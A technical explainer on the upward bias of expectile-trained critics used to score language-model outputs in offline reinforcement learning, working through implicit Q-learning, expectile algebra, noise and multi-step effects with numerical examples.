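# The optimistic bias of expectile-trained critics that score language model outputs

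## Critics that score text, and what counts as optimism

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, or from a particular action taken in it. A critic for a language model takes finished or partial text and estimates the total reward that will follow. Developers use these estimates to choose among the model's possible continuations.

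Most critics estimate an average outcome, but an expectile-trained critic is designed to estimate a higher value. A parameter τ between 0 and 1 sets how heavily its training loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When τ is above 0.5, underestimates are penalized more, which moves the estimate from the average outcome in the training data towards the best one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and mazes. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) applied it to language models. Researchers disagree on whether "optimistic" is the right word for such a critic, mostly because they compare its scores with different things.

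### One conversation in numbers

Snell and colleagues used a guessing game built on the Visual Dialogue dataset as one of their tasks. A questioner tries to work out what is in a picture by asking a second speaker who can see it. The questioner loses 1 point for each turn after which the dialogue is still not enough to identify the picture. When a turn makes it enough, the questioner loses no points and the game ends. In a harder variant, the questioner loses 2 more points every time the other speaker says "yes" or "no".

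The state, s, is the dialogue so far. The action, a, is what the questioner writes next, and the reward is the points that follow. A policy is whatever process picks the actions. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) defines the Q-value Q(s,a) as the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that this policy would take, and the advantage of an action is Q − V. Q depends on the policy because a question is worth more when a good questioner asks the next one.

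As a hypothetical example, suppose that at a certain point in the game the questioners in the dataset asked "Is it sunny?" 80% of the time and went on to score −9 on average, and otherwise asked "What is the dog doing?" and went on to score −4 on average. An ordinary critic would learn the overall average, V = −8, which gives the dog question an advantage of +4 and the weather question an advantage of −1. An expectile critic with τ = 0.9 would learn V ≈ −5.5 from the same data.

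### Tokens, replies and steps

"What the questioner writes next" could mean a whole question or only its first word. Snell and colleagues treat each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action, with a special token to end the turn, so a question of ten tokens involves about ten decisions. This lets the critic steer a sentence while the model is still writing it, but a reward at the end of a long conversation has to be passed back through every token before it. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, token-level implicit language Q-learning took more than ten days to converge on one task, while plain imitation of the successful examples took less than a day.

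Zhou and colleagues therefore have their critic score whole replies. This reduces the number of decisions to one per turn, but the critic must then handle what they call an "enormous, variable-size action space".

Reasoning steps lie in between. A step may be one line of a worked solution or one action an agent takes on a web page. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a critic that scores steps of the second kind. Two small networks take the language model's internal state at the final token as input, one to predict Q and the other to predict V, and the V network is trained with an expectile loss. A critic can also work at more than one level. The critic in *VETTA* (2026), a system that trains agents on their own fresh attempts, predicts one value before each reply and another before each token inside it.

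### Learning from a log

Training a model through live conversations with real people is slow and expensive. In offline reinforcement learning, the critic instead learns from a fixed dataset of past conversations, and no new ones are collected. The process that produced the dataset, whether people, an older model or a mixture, is called the behaviour policy, as is a model trained to imitate that process. The dataset records what happened after the things people said, but not what would have happened if they had said something else.

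The simplest way to train a critic on a log is to use the sum of the rewards that followed each action as its target. Bootstrapping instead sets the target for Q(s,a) to the immediate reward plus the critic's current estimate for the next state, sometimes reduced slightly by a discount factor γ. This lets the critic combine the good opening of one conversation with the good ending of another, even if no single conversation in the log had both. But an error in the estimate for a late state also becomes part of the target for the state before it.

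What the critic learns depends on which estimate of the next state's value goes into the target. One choice is the Q-value of the next action in the log. This is safe, but it teaches the critic the value of continuing as the behaviour policy did, including its mediocre actions. Classical Q-learning instead uses the highest Q-value among all possible next actions. Nobody can compute that maximum when the actions are replies, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens.

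For single tokens the maximum is easy to compute, since the network can output one Q-value for every entry in the vocabulary, but the result is unreliable. If a thousand candidates are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score will be about 3.2 points too high, because taking the maximum selects the largest error. Offline training can't correct this error by trying the overrated action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how such errors compound geometrically when the maximum feeds back into the targets. It also describes experiments from 2019 in which standard algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the half-trained agent that had produced it, and more data widened the gap.

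Kostrikov and colleagues restrict the maximum to actions that the behaviour policy takes with non-zero probability, which is called the in-support maximum. They approximate it without a search by fitting V to an upper expectile of the Q-values of logged actions and using that V in the bootstrapped target. The critic never scores a reply that is missing from the log during training, but it does so constantly in use, and its errors on these new replies are a separate source of inflated scores.

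### Two ways to use the scores

The generator is the language model whose candidates the critic scores when it is in use. It may closely imitate the behaviour policy or be a quite different model.

Snell and colleagues use the critic to shift the token probabilities of a model that imitates the log. At every position, they add β(Q − V) to each token's log-probability, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 1, an advantage of 0.7 about doubles a token's weight before rescaling. V is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels in the rescaling. An inflated V can therefore change the model's output only through the Q-values trained on it.

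The other use is re-ranking, or best-of-N, which means sampling N candidates, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest Q. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses the smallest possible case, with two candidates. At every turn, a dialogue model drafts both a clarifying question and a direct answer, and the user sees whichever has the higher Q. The critic follows the design of Zhou and colleagues. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, re-rank with an expectile-trained critic. Every four hours of a patient's stay, a language model that imitates clinicians proposes N treatments out of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs, and the critic ranks them, favoring those on which its two Q-networks roughly agree. This critic takes the patient's measurements as numbers and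 is not given the text.

Both uses depend only on differences between scores, so a critic that scores every candidate 3 points too high still selects the same one. But a critic can get the overall level of the scores right and be useless for ranking. The training loss for one of the choosers in *When to Ask, When to Answer* includes a term for the gap between the two drafts, because without it the network can learn the level that both drafts share and leave the gap near zero.

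### Optimistic compared with what?

A score is too high only relative to something. For a critic trained on a log there are three candidates for that something:

- (a) the behaviour policy's average, meaning what the people or models behind the log went on to achieve from that state;
- (b) the in-support maximum, meaning what the best of the logged actions would achieve, with the best logged action taken at every later turn as well;
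- (c) what the actual generator will achieve from there, run the way its developers run it, including any re-ranking at later turns.

In the guessing game (a) is −8 and (b) is −4. The expectile estimate of −5.5 is 2.5 points above the first and 1.5 below the second. Where it stands against (c) depends on the generator. One that asks the dog question 60% of the time will average −6, so the estimate is about half a point too high. One that asks it 80% of the time will average −5, and now the same estimate is about half a point too low. (This holds the worth of each question fixed. In a real conversation a better generator would also do better afterwards, and both numbers would rise.)

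An expectile critic's estimate exceeds (a) by design when τ is above 0.5 and the logged actions differ in value. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a paper on robot fleets, describes the estimate as "biased toward higher-valued dataset actions" and presents this bias as the method's benefit.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the exact solution never exceeds yardstick (b), whatever the value of τ. The proof does not cover a neural network fitted to a finite log, and it requires the expectile to be taken over actions only. If the expectile is also taken over chance events, a high value may reflect one lucky outcome rather than a good action. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore train V separately and let Q average over chance outcomes. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies the asymmetric loss directly to Q.

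As for (c), the expectile loss does not refer to the generator. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, aim at (c) directly by training V on replies sampled from the current model. The sepsis critic learned from records of how clinicians treated patients, so its scores do not predict how patients would fare under the language model's re-ranked choices. Pei and colleagues estimate that separately, using statistical methods that judge a new policy from old records rather than from a trial. They report a gain of 0.214 over the clinician reference, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

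The three also differ in how easy they are to check. Averaging the logged outcomes gives (a), and running the generator gives (c) if the task allows it. Checking (b) requires knowing the true value of every action the behaviour policy might have taken, which is possible only in toy problems.

### The same expectile under opposite names

Rawat writes in a March 2026 survey that τ "controls the degree of optimism within the data support". Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same expectile loss, with a typical τ of 0.7, in *From Suboptimal to Optimal*, a paper on offline reinforcement learning with flow models (a kind of generative model). They write that V becomes a high expectile "rather than a simple average", and that this gives "more conservative value estimates".

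Rawat's sentence is true if (a) is the baseline and (b) is the upper limit. Raising τ lifts the estimate above the average value of the logged actions, but if computed exactly, the estimate never exceeds the value of the best one.

Lu and colleagues draw comparison (a), and by that comparison their sentence is backwards. In the guessing game, τ = 0.7 gives V ≈ −7.2, which is higher than the average of −8 and so less conservative. Their sentence is true against (b), because −7.2 is well below −4, and even more clearly true against the unrestricted maximum of classical Q-learning, which is probably the comparison they had in mind. A more charitable reading is that the sentence refers to advantages. They use V as the baseline for the advantage, and a higher baseline means that fewer actions count as better than expected. That would make the *advantages* conservative, though hardly the values.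 They also refer to "upper-bound estimates" in the same passage, which fits (a) but not (b).

The terminology is confusing partly because these critics usually contain another device that lowers scores. Lu and colleagues train two Q-networks and take the lower of the two predictions, as Kostrikov and colleagues did before them. Snell and colleagues use "value conservatism" to mean a conservative penalty, an added training term that lowers the Q-values of tokens absent from the data. Pei and colleagues also speak of a "conservative value" from a critic that they trained with an upper expectile. The same critic can thus be biased upwards by its expectile and downwards by a penalty or a minimum, and readers can't tell which effect is larger from the word "optimistic" or "conservative".

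## How the expectile loss pulls an estimate towards the best outcome in the data

The upward lean of an expectile critic comes from a small change to ordinary regression. Write u = Q(s,a) − V(s) for the gap between the Q-value of a logged action and the critic's estimate for the state. Ordinary regression minimizes the average of u², and the V that achieves this is the mean. The expectile loss gives each squared gap a weight:

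L(u) = |τ − 1(u<0)| · u²

The term 1(u<0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, so the weight is τ when V is too low for the action and 1 − τ when V is too high. With τ = 0.9, an estimate 2 points too low gives a loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and an estimate 2 points too high gives a loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

The loss is much older than its use in critics. *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (Newey and Powell, 1987) used it to fit linear regressions and to test whether the errors around the fitted line are symmetric and equally spread. In the critic of Kostrikov and colleagues, the data points are the Q-values of the actions that the behaviour policy takes in one state.

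To find the V with the lowest average loss, set the derivative with respect to V to zero. Each action contributes −2 times its weight times u, so the weighted gaps have to cancel out:

τ · E[(Q − V)₊] = (1 − τ) · E[(V − Q)₊]

Here E is the average over the behaviour policy's actions, and the subscript + means that negative gaps count as zero. The average on the left is the mean shortfall, or how far V falls short of the better actions, and the average on the right is the mean excess, or how far V exceeds the worse ones. The V that satisfies this balance condition is the τ-expectile.

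In the guessing game (80% weather questions averaging −9, 20% dog questions averaging −4), the two sides balance at V = −5.54 when τ = 0.9. The mean shortfall is 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31 and the mean excess is 0.8 × 3.46 = 2.77. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, both come to 0.28. Training a neural network by gradient descent moves V towards this point. If V starts at the mean of −8, the dog questions push it up with an average force of 0.2 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.72, while the weather questions push it down with a force of 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. V rises until the two forces are equal.

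Holzmann and Klar (2015), in *Expectile Asymptotics*, give a rearrangement of the balance condition that measures the lean directly:

V − mean = (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) × mean shortfall

At τ = 0.9 the factor is 8, so the estimate in the guessing game exceeds the average by 8 × 0.31, or about 2.5 points. If every action in a state is equally good, the shortfall is zero and the estimate equals the average, whatever the value of τ. An expectile critic is therefore more optimistic in states where the logged actions differ a lot in value.

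### Why τ = 0.9 is not the 90th percentile

A quantile (the general term for a percentile) minimizes a similar loss, with the same two weights but |u| in place of u². Without the square, the balance depends only on how many actions lie on each side of the estimate, not on how far away they are. *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality* (2026) notes that expectiles "retain quantitative information on the magnitude of deviations".

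A quantile and an expectile with the same τ can differ a lot. If the Q-values of the actions in a state are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 0.9 quantile is 0.90 but the 0.9 expectile is 0.75. In the guessing game, the quantile is −9 for any τ below 0.8 and −4 for any τ above it, while the expectile rises smoothly from −9 to −4 as τ increases. If the dog question had led to −1 instead of −4, the 0.9 expectile would rise from −5.5 to −3.5, but the 0.7 quantile would stay at −9 because the dog question's value was already above it.

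Holzmann and Klar describe this sensitivity as a lack of robustness. A single wrongly recorded reward of 1,000 can move an expectile a long way, but it barely moves a quantile. However, *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) lists faster computation and smoother estimates among the advantages of expectiles.

The choice of expectiles over quantiles for critics was mostly practical. Kostrikov and colleagues note that quantiles would also have worked in their method, but the expectile needed only a small change to the squared error that such critics already use, and it did somewhat better in their trials. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) later compared the two on simulated robots and mazes. Both did well when the agent took the highest-scoring of several sampled actions, and the expectile did best overall.

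### When every reply either succeeds or fails

Many language tasks have only two outcomes: a proof checks or it doesn't, and code passes its tests or fails them. Score success as 1 and failure as 0, and let p be the share of the behaviour policy's actions that succeed. The balance condition becomes τ·p·(1 − V) = (1 − τ)·(1 − p)·V, which rearranges to

V/(1 − V) = τ/(1 − τ) × p/(1 − p)

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so the expectile multiplies the odds by τ/(1 − τ), which is about 2.3 at τ = 0.7, 9 at τ = 0.9 and 99 at τ = 0.99. Drapeau and Tadese (2019) use an equivalent curve in finance in *Dual Representation of Expectile based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties*. The values below are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

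| Share of actions that succeed | V at τ = 0.5 | V at τ = 0.7 | V at τ = 0.9 | V at τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The table assumes that the choice of action determines the outcome. If instead every reply had a 10% chance of success, every Q-value would be 0.10, and V would be 0.10 at any τ. A critic that applied the expectile loss to the raw outcomes would give the same estimate in both cases, 0.50 at τ = 0.9.

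Weighting errors unevenly can also reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose every reply in one state earns partial credit of 0.4, while in another state one reply in ten earns 1 and the rest earn nothing. The first state has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.1, but the lower 0.9 expectile, 0.4 against 0.5. Which ranking is right depends on how often the generator will produce a reply that earns 1.

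### The policy that the estimate belongs to

The balance condition has another form, which Holzmann and Klar state for any random variable. Solving it for V gives a weighted average:

V = Σ μ(a)·w(a)·Q(a) / Σ μ(a)·w(a)

Here μ(a) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, and the weight w(a) is τ for actions better than V and 1 − τ for the others. So V is an ordinary average over a reweighted behaviour policy, called the implicit policy, in which actions better than V count τ/(1 − τ) times as much as the rest.

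Kostrikov and colleagues showed that their method approaches Q-learning as τ approaches 1, but not which policy's values the critic learns when τ is 0.7 or 0.9. A theorem in *IDQL*, by Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, identifies this implicit policy for any convex loss f whose slope is zero when the gap Q − V is zero. The policy multiplies each action's probability in the data by |f′(Q − V)|/|Q − V|. For the expectile loss, the slope is proportional to the gap on each side, so the division leaves only the two weights, τ for actions valued above V and 1 − τ for those below. For the quantile loss, the slope has a constant size on each side, so the distance stays in the denominator and the implicit policy concentrates on actions with values near the quantile.

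In the guessing game, the implicit policy at τ = 0.9 asks about the dog 69% of the time instead of 20%. A questioner that did this really would average −5.54 if the two Q-values are right. The estimate is therefore too high only for a generator that does worse than the implicit policy.

A result that Drapeau and Tadese take from earlier work in finance shows how good the implicit policy is. The upper expectile is the highest average that any reweighting can reach if its largest weight is at most τ/(1 − τ) times its smallest. (In finance the variable is a loss, so the upper expectile is a cautious figure.) For a critic with τ = 0.9, this means that no policy can beat V unless it raises the odds of some action relative to another by more than a factor of nine. A generator that stays closer to the behaviour policy than that will at best match the estimate, and will usually fall below it.

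Best-of-N re-ranking with a perfect critic succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives another way to gauge the expectile's optimism. At p = 0.1, seven samples give 0.52, close to the expectile of 0.50 at τ = 0.9. With the same τ, the expectile at p = 0.01 is 0.08, which matches eight or nine samples, and at p = 0.5 it matches three or four. So for hard tasks, an expectile estimate at τ = 0.9 is roughly the success rate the generator would reach with best-of-eight and a perfect critic. These equivalences are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from a published comparison.

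In practice, though, the implicit policy is rarely the one used to choose actions. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that sampling from it worked less well than taking the action with the highest Q-value among the samples. They attributed this to the implicit policy's remaining chance of picking a poor action. In the guessing game, it still asks about the weather 31% of the time. Shifting log-probabilities by β(Q − V), as Snell and colleagues do with tokens, produces another policy. If the shift applied to whole questions in the guessing game, it would match the implicit policy only at β ≈ 0.44. V is too high for the shifted policy when β is smaller and too low when β is larger. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues derive an exponential loss whose V fits this kind of shift, but critics they trained with it were unstable and scored lower.

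All of this assumes that the Q-values are correct. The expectile loss gives the same extra weight to a high Q-value whether the action is good or the critic overrates it. Suppose that all actions in a state are equally good and that the critic's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The balance condition then puts V about 0.34 points too high at τ = 0.7 and 0.86 points too high at τ = 0.9. These overestimates are much smaller than the 3.2 points from taking the maximum over a thousand candidates, but no policy can obtain the extra value.

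In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect of such errors in a toy problem with a handful of states by adding random noise to the Q-values before computing the training targets. When the target used a maximum, the estimates settled above the true optimum, though the overestimate was smaller when the rewards of the two competing actions were further apart. The noise had little effect when the target used an average instead.

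They also trained expectile critics on simulated locomotion tasks and compared the estimates with the returns the agents went on to collect. The overestimate grew with τ. This is some of the most direct evidence that the upward pull appears in trained networks as well as in the algebra, although the agents were not language models. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was error. Even if every Q-value is exact, an agent that acts on its current policy should get a lower return than the expectile of that policy's Q-values, because the expectile reflects an implicit policy that is better than the current one. Their critics also applied the expectile loss directly to Q, so lucky transitions could raise the estimates too.

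### The limit as τ approaches 1

Kostrikov and colleagues rely on a lemma that, as τ approaches 1, the expectile of a bounded random variable approaches its supremum, the smallest number that the variable never exceeds. Expectiles rise with τ and never pass the supremum, so they must converge, but Kostrikov and colleagues only sketch the proof and assert without proof that the limit is the supremum rather than a lower number. Holzmann and Klar supply this missing step with a proposition that, as τ runs from 0 to 1, the expectile rises continuously through every value strictly between the variable's lowest and highest.

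The lemma also follows directly from the balance condition, by a short proof that neither paper gives in this form. Let X be the variable, x* its supremum, and R the distance from its lowest value to x*.

- V cannot exceed x*. If it did, there would be no shortfall on the left side of the balance condition to offset the excess on the right.
- Choose any small margin ε and suppose that V is at or below x* − ε. By the definition of the supremum, X exceeds x* − ε with some positive probability. The mean shortfall is then at least c = E[(X − (x* − ε))₊], which is greater than zero and doesn't depend on τ. The mean excess is at most R.
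- The balance condition now requires τ·c ≤ (1 − τ)·R, or τ/(1 − τ) ≤ R/c. But τ/(1 − τ) grows without limit as τ approaches 1, while R/c stays fixed. Beyond some τ the supposition must fail, and from there on V lies within ε of x*.

The lemma implies that, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among the behaviour policy's actions in a state, however rare the best action is. The rarer that action, the smaller c is and the closer τ must be to 1 to bring V near the maximum. In the success-or-failure case, raising V to 0.99 takes τ ≈ 0.9989 when one action in ten succeeds and τ ≈ 0.99999 when one in a thousand does. Even when Q-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes τ ≈ 0.9999. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 and 0.9 in their experiments, far from the limit in the lemma.

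### Sampling noise in an expectile

A real log contains a finite number of actions, so the critic can only estimate the expectile. A high τ gives most of the weight to a few good outcomes, which makes V depend on how many of them the log happens to contain.

Holzmann and Klar derive the size of this noise for large samples. Their formula multiplies each gap between an outcome and V by its weight, τ or 1 − τ. The standard error of the expectile is the standard deviation of these weighted gaps, divided by the average weight and by √n, where n is the sample size. For p = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, the weighted gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the average weight is 0.18, so the standard error is 0.83/√n. The standard error of the plain mean is 0.30/√n, so the expectile is about 2.8 times as noisy.

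The odds formula leads to the same figure more quickly. V is a function of p, so a small error in the observed success rate changes V by that error times the slope of the function. With r = τ/(1 − τ), the slope is

r / (1 + (r − 1)p)²

and an equivalent expression appears in one of Drapeau and Tadese's proofs. It comes to 2.8 at p = 0.1 and 7.7 at p = 0.01. With 100 logged actions and a true success rate of 1%, the mean is 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.01, and the expectile is 0.083 with a standard error of about 0.077. Getting an expectile as precise as the mean would take about 8 times as much data at p = 0.1 and about 60 times as much at p = 0.01. (These multiples are derived from the slope and not from a simulation.)

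The slope falls below 1 once more than a quarter of the actions succeed, and at p = 0.5 the expectile has only 0.36 times the noise of the mean. The expectile is therefore noisier than the mean only in hard states, where success is rare. The extra noise doesn't make two hard states harder to tell apart, at least when outcomes are strictly success or failure, because the same slope also magnifies the difference between their values. It becomes a problem when V is part of the training target for an earlier state, because V's absolute error is then added to rewards that have not been magnified.

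These formulas assume that no outcome falls exactly on the expectile. Whole-number scores can easily violate this assumption, and Holzmann and Klar prove that the errors then no longer follow a normal distribution, even in very large samples. In their example, a variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the 0.8 expectile is exactly 1. Inserting these probabilities into their theorem gives a lopsided distribution, in which errors above the true value spread about 2.2 times as widely as errors below it.

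On small samples, the method is on average less optimistic than its τ suggests. Suppose a critic is trained on ten replies to one prompt, from a behaviour policy that succeeds 10% of the time. At τ = 0.9 the true expectile is 0.50. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten replies succeeds, which gives an estimate of 0. One success gives 0.50, two give 0.69 and three give 0.79. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is 0.38 rather than 0.50.

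When the data contain only one reply from a state, the expectile equals the value of that reply at any τ, so there is no upward bias. This is the normal situation for text, since two long conversations almost never pass through exactly the same state. A critic that memorized its training data would therefore learn no optimism. The bias arises only because the network gives similar states similar values, so that replies from one conversation affect the estimate for another. Kostrikov and colleagues credit the method's estimate of the best action to this kind of generalization. But if the network groups an easy prompt with a hard one, the easy prompt's higher scores will raise the estimate for the hard prompt, as if they came from better replies.

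## How implicit Q-learning passes the optimism back through a sequence

An expectile raises the value of a single state, given the Q-values of the actions taken there. Implicit Q-learning, the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues, uses this raised value in the training target for the action that led to the state. Optimism about the end of a conversation therefore also raises the value estimates at its beginning.

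### The three losses

The algorithm trains a V network, a Q network and a policy on logged data:

1. Fit V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s,a) over the logged actions, using the asymmetric loss.
2. Fit Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error, where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state.
3. Train the policy to imitate the logged actions, giving each one the weight exp(β(Q − V)).

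The first two losses depend on each other, so training alternates between them, one gradient step at a time. Training fits V to a slowly updated copy of the Q network, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network after each step. This prevents V's target from changing too quickly.

In the guessing game, the last state had an average value of −8 and a 0.9 expectile of −5.54. Suppose a questioner reached it by asking "Is it outdoors?" one turn earlier, for a reward of −1. With γ = 1, the Q-value of that question is −1 − 5.54 = −6.54, compared with −9 for a critic that uses the average. If the log contains other questions from the earlier turn, the expectile over those questions raises the value estimate further above the average, and this increase goes into the target for the turn before that.

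The third loss is advantage-weighted regression. With β = 1 and the values above, the dog question gets a weight of 4.7 and the weather question a weight of 0.03, so the trained policy asks about the dog 97% of the time instead of 20%. A β near zero gives plain imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 3 for simulated walking and running and β = 10 for mazes, and they capped the weights at 100. An error in V changes how much a state counts in training, but not which action the policy favors there. With β = 3, a V that is 1 point too high cuts the weight of every example from that state by a factor of 20.

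The policy doesn't affect V or Q, so developers can skip the third loss and use Q to rank a language model's candidates.

### Why V and Q are separate

Kostrikov and colleagues first consider a simpler version with one network and one loss. It fits Q(s,a) directly to an upper expectile of r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the next logged action. This target varies partly because some next actions are better than others, and partly because chance leads to better or worse next states. In a dialogue, chance includes what the other speaker says.

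Suppose a vague question in the guessing game draws a detailed answer one time in five, for a final score of −2, and a useless answer otherwise, for a final score of −10. A precise question always leads to −6. The vague question is worse on average, at −8.4, but the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is about −4.5, so a critic trained on that expectile would rank it first. With separate Q and V networks, the squared error in the Q loss averages over the other speaker's answers, which gives −8.4 for the vague question and −6 for the precise one. The V loss then takes the expectile only over the questions.

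*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) describes a network trained in the simpler way as potentially "risk-seeking", but still applies the expectile loss directly to Q in its experiments, arguing that deterministic environments don't need the second network. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* proves that an expectile over the targets can exceed the optimal Q-value by at most (2τ − 1)/(2(1 − τ)) standard deviations of the target. That is 0.67 standard deviations at τ = 0.7, 4 at τ = 0.9 and 49 at τ = 0.99. This bound is loose. For the vague question, it allows a lift of 12.8 points, while the actual lift is 3.9.

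Some critics learn from sequences of states without a record of the actions, so they can't tell whether a good action or good luck produced a good outcome. *HIQL* (2023), which trains such a critic to reach goals in mazes and other simulated tasks, points out that the critic therefore in effect treats all chance as controllable. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) acknowledges the same bias in a similar critic but reports that it performs well in practice.

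The bias is easiest to see in the teleport mazes of *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from logged data to reach goals. A teleporter moves the agent to one of three exits at random, and some exits may leave it unable to reach the goal. The route looks good because a few logged trajectories were lucky. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure a "path mirage" and describe how the inflated values spread to earlier states. They look for states from which the future is hard to predict, and avoid routes through them if any observed branch leads to a dead end. They also train the value function on short segments of each trajectory, so that one lucky event cannot raise the values of states far before it.

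For language models, this bias depends on where chance enters. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions within a reply or a written proof are deterministic. *HIQL* notes that even a critic trained without actions is unbiased when the dynamics are deterministic. Chance enters when a user answers, a web page returns something unexpected, or a score depends on which human grader gives it.

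Experiments on simulated robots give some reason to doubt that the second network is worth having. Omura and colleagues added random noise to the actions of a one-legged hopping robot and trained agents with and without a separate V network. The agents with only a Q network scored higher at every noise level, which Omura and colleagues attribute to approximation error from the extra network. With τ fixed at 0.7, however, the Q-only agents' scores fell faster as the noise grew, as expected from the argument about lucky transitions. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning* also found that applying an expectile directly to Q worked much better than using a separate V, though the version with V used settings carried over from the paper's own method. The agents in both comparisons kept collecting new experience, so they could try an overrated action and discover the mistake, which a critic trained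 only on a log cannot do.

### What the theorems prove

Let V_τ and Q_τ be the functions that solve the first two losses exactly, and let μ be the behaviour policy. They satisfy

V_τ(s) = the τ-expectile of Q_τ(s,a) over actions a drawn from μ

Q_τ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V_τ(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. Kostrikov and colleagues prove three results about these functions.

- V_τ never falls as τ rises. The proof replaces a lower τ with a higher one at the first step of the sequence, then at the second, and so on. No replacement can lower the value.
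- V_τ never exceeds the in-support maximum, which is yardstick (b). An expectile is a weighted average of Q-values, so it cannot be higher than the best of them, and the same holds at every later state.
- V_τ approaches the in-support maximum as τ approaches 1.

The implicit Q-learning paper derives the last result from the bound and the lemma that the τ-expectile of a bounded random variable approaches the variable's supremum as τ approaches 1. The derivation leaves out a step, because the lemma applies to a fixed random variable and Q_τ changes with τ.

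To close the gap, we can fix any τ₀ and consider each τ above it. Q_τ is at least as high as Q_τ₀, so V_τ is at least the τ-expectile of Q_τ₀. Since Q_τ₀ is fixed, the lemma applies, and the limit of V_τ is at least the highest Q_τ₀ in the state. This is true for every τ₀, so the limit of V_τ is at least the highest limiting Q-value. It can't be higher, because V_τ is an average of Q-values. The limiting V therefore equals the maximum of the limiting Q in every state, and when γ is below 1, only the in-support optimum has this property.

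These results assume bounded values, losses minimized exactly over the full data distribution, and an expectile taken over actions only. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses an expectile taken over actions and next states together. This expectile also rises with τ and stays bounded, but the paper shows that it converges to the in-support optimum only when transitions are deterministic. *Value Forcing* (2026) applies the original limit to a critic that derives its V and Q estimates from the velocities of a flow model.

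The exact solution underestimates yardstick (b) at the usual expectile settings of 0.7 and 0.9 wherever the logged actions differ in value, and the shortfall can become very large over a long sequence.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the behaviour policy goes right at each step half the time, and a single wrong step means failure. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and γ = 1. In the last state, the right action has a Q-value of 1 and the wrong one a Q-value of 0, so by the odds formula the expectile is τ. In the state before that, the right action is worth τ and the wrong one 0, so the expectile is τ². After ten steps back, V is τ¹⁰. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

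| Steps to go | Behaviour average | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 | Best logged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.000000001 | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 1 |

At ten steps with τ = 0.9, the estimate is about 350 times the behaviour average but only about a third of what the best logged actions achieve. Staying close to the maximum on longer tasks requires a higher τ. An estimate of 0.5 requires τ = 0.933 over ten steps and τ = 0.993 over a hundred.

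The size of the bias also depends on how finely the critic divides the text. A critic that scores whole replies treats all ten steps as a single action, so it applies the expectile only once, to a success rate of 0.001. At τ = 0.9, this gives an estimate of 0.009. The step-by-step critic's estimate, with the same log and the same τ, is 0.35, about 40 times as high. A reply of 200 tokens does not contain 200 decisions like these, though, because where every plausible next token leads to the same result, the Q-values are equal and the expectile adds nothing.

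The raised values make the actions easier to rank. At the first of the ten steps, the right action scores 0.002 higher than the wrong one under the ordinary critic and 0.39 higher under the τ = 0.9 critic. If the network's typical error is 0.05, only the second difference is large enough to detect.

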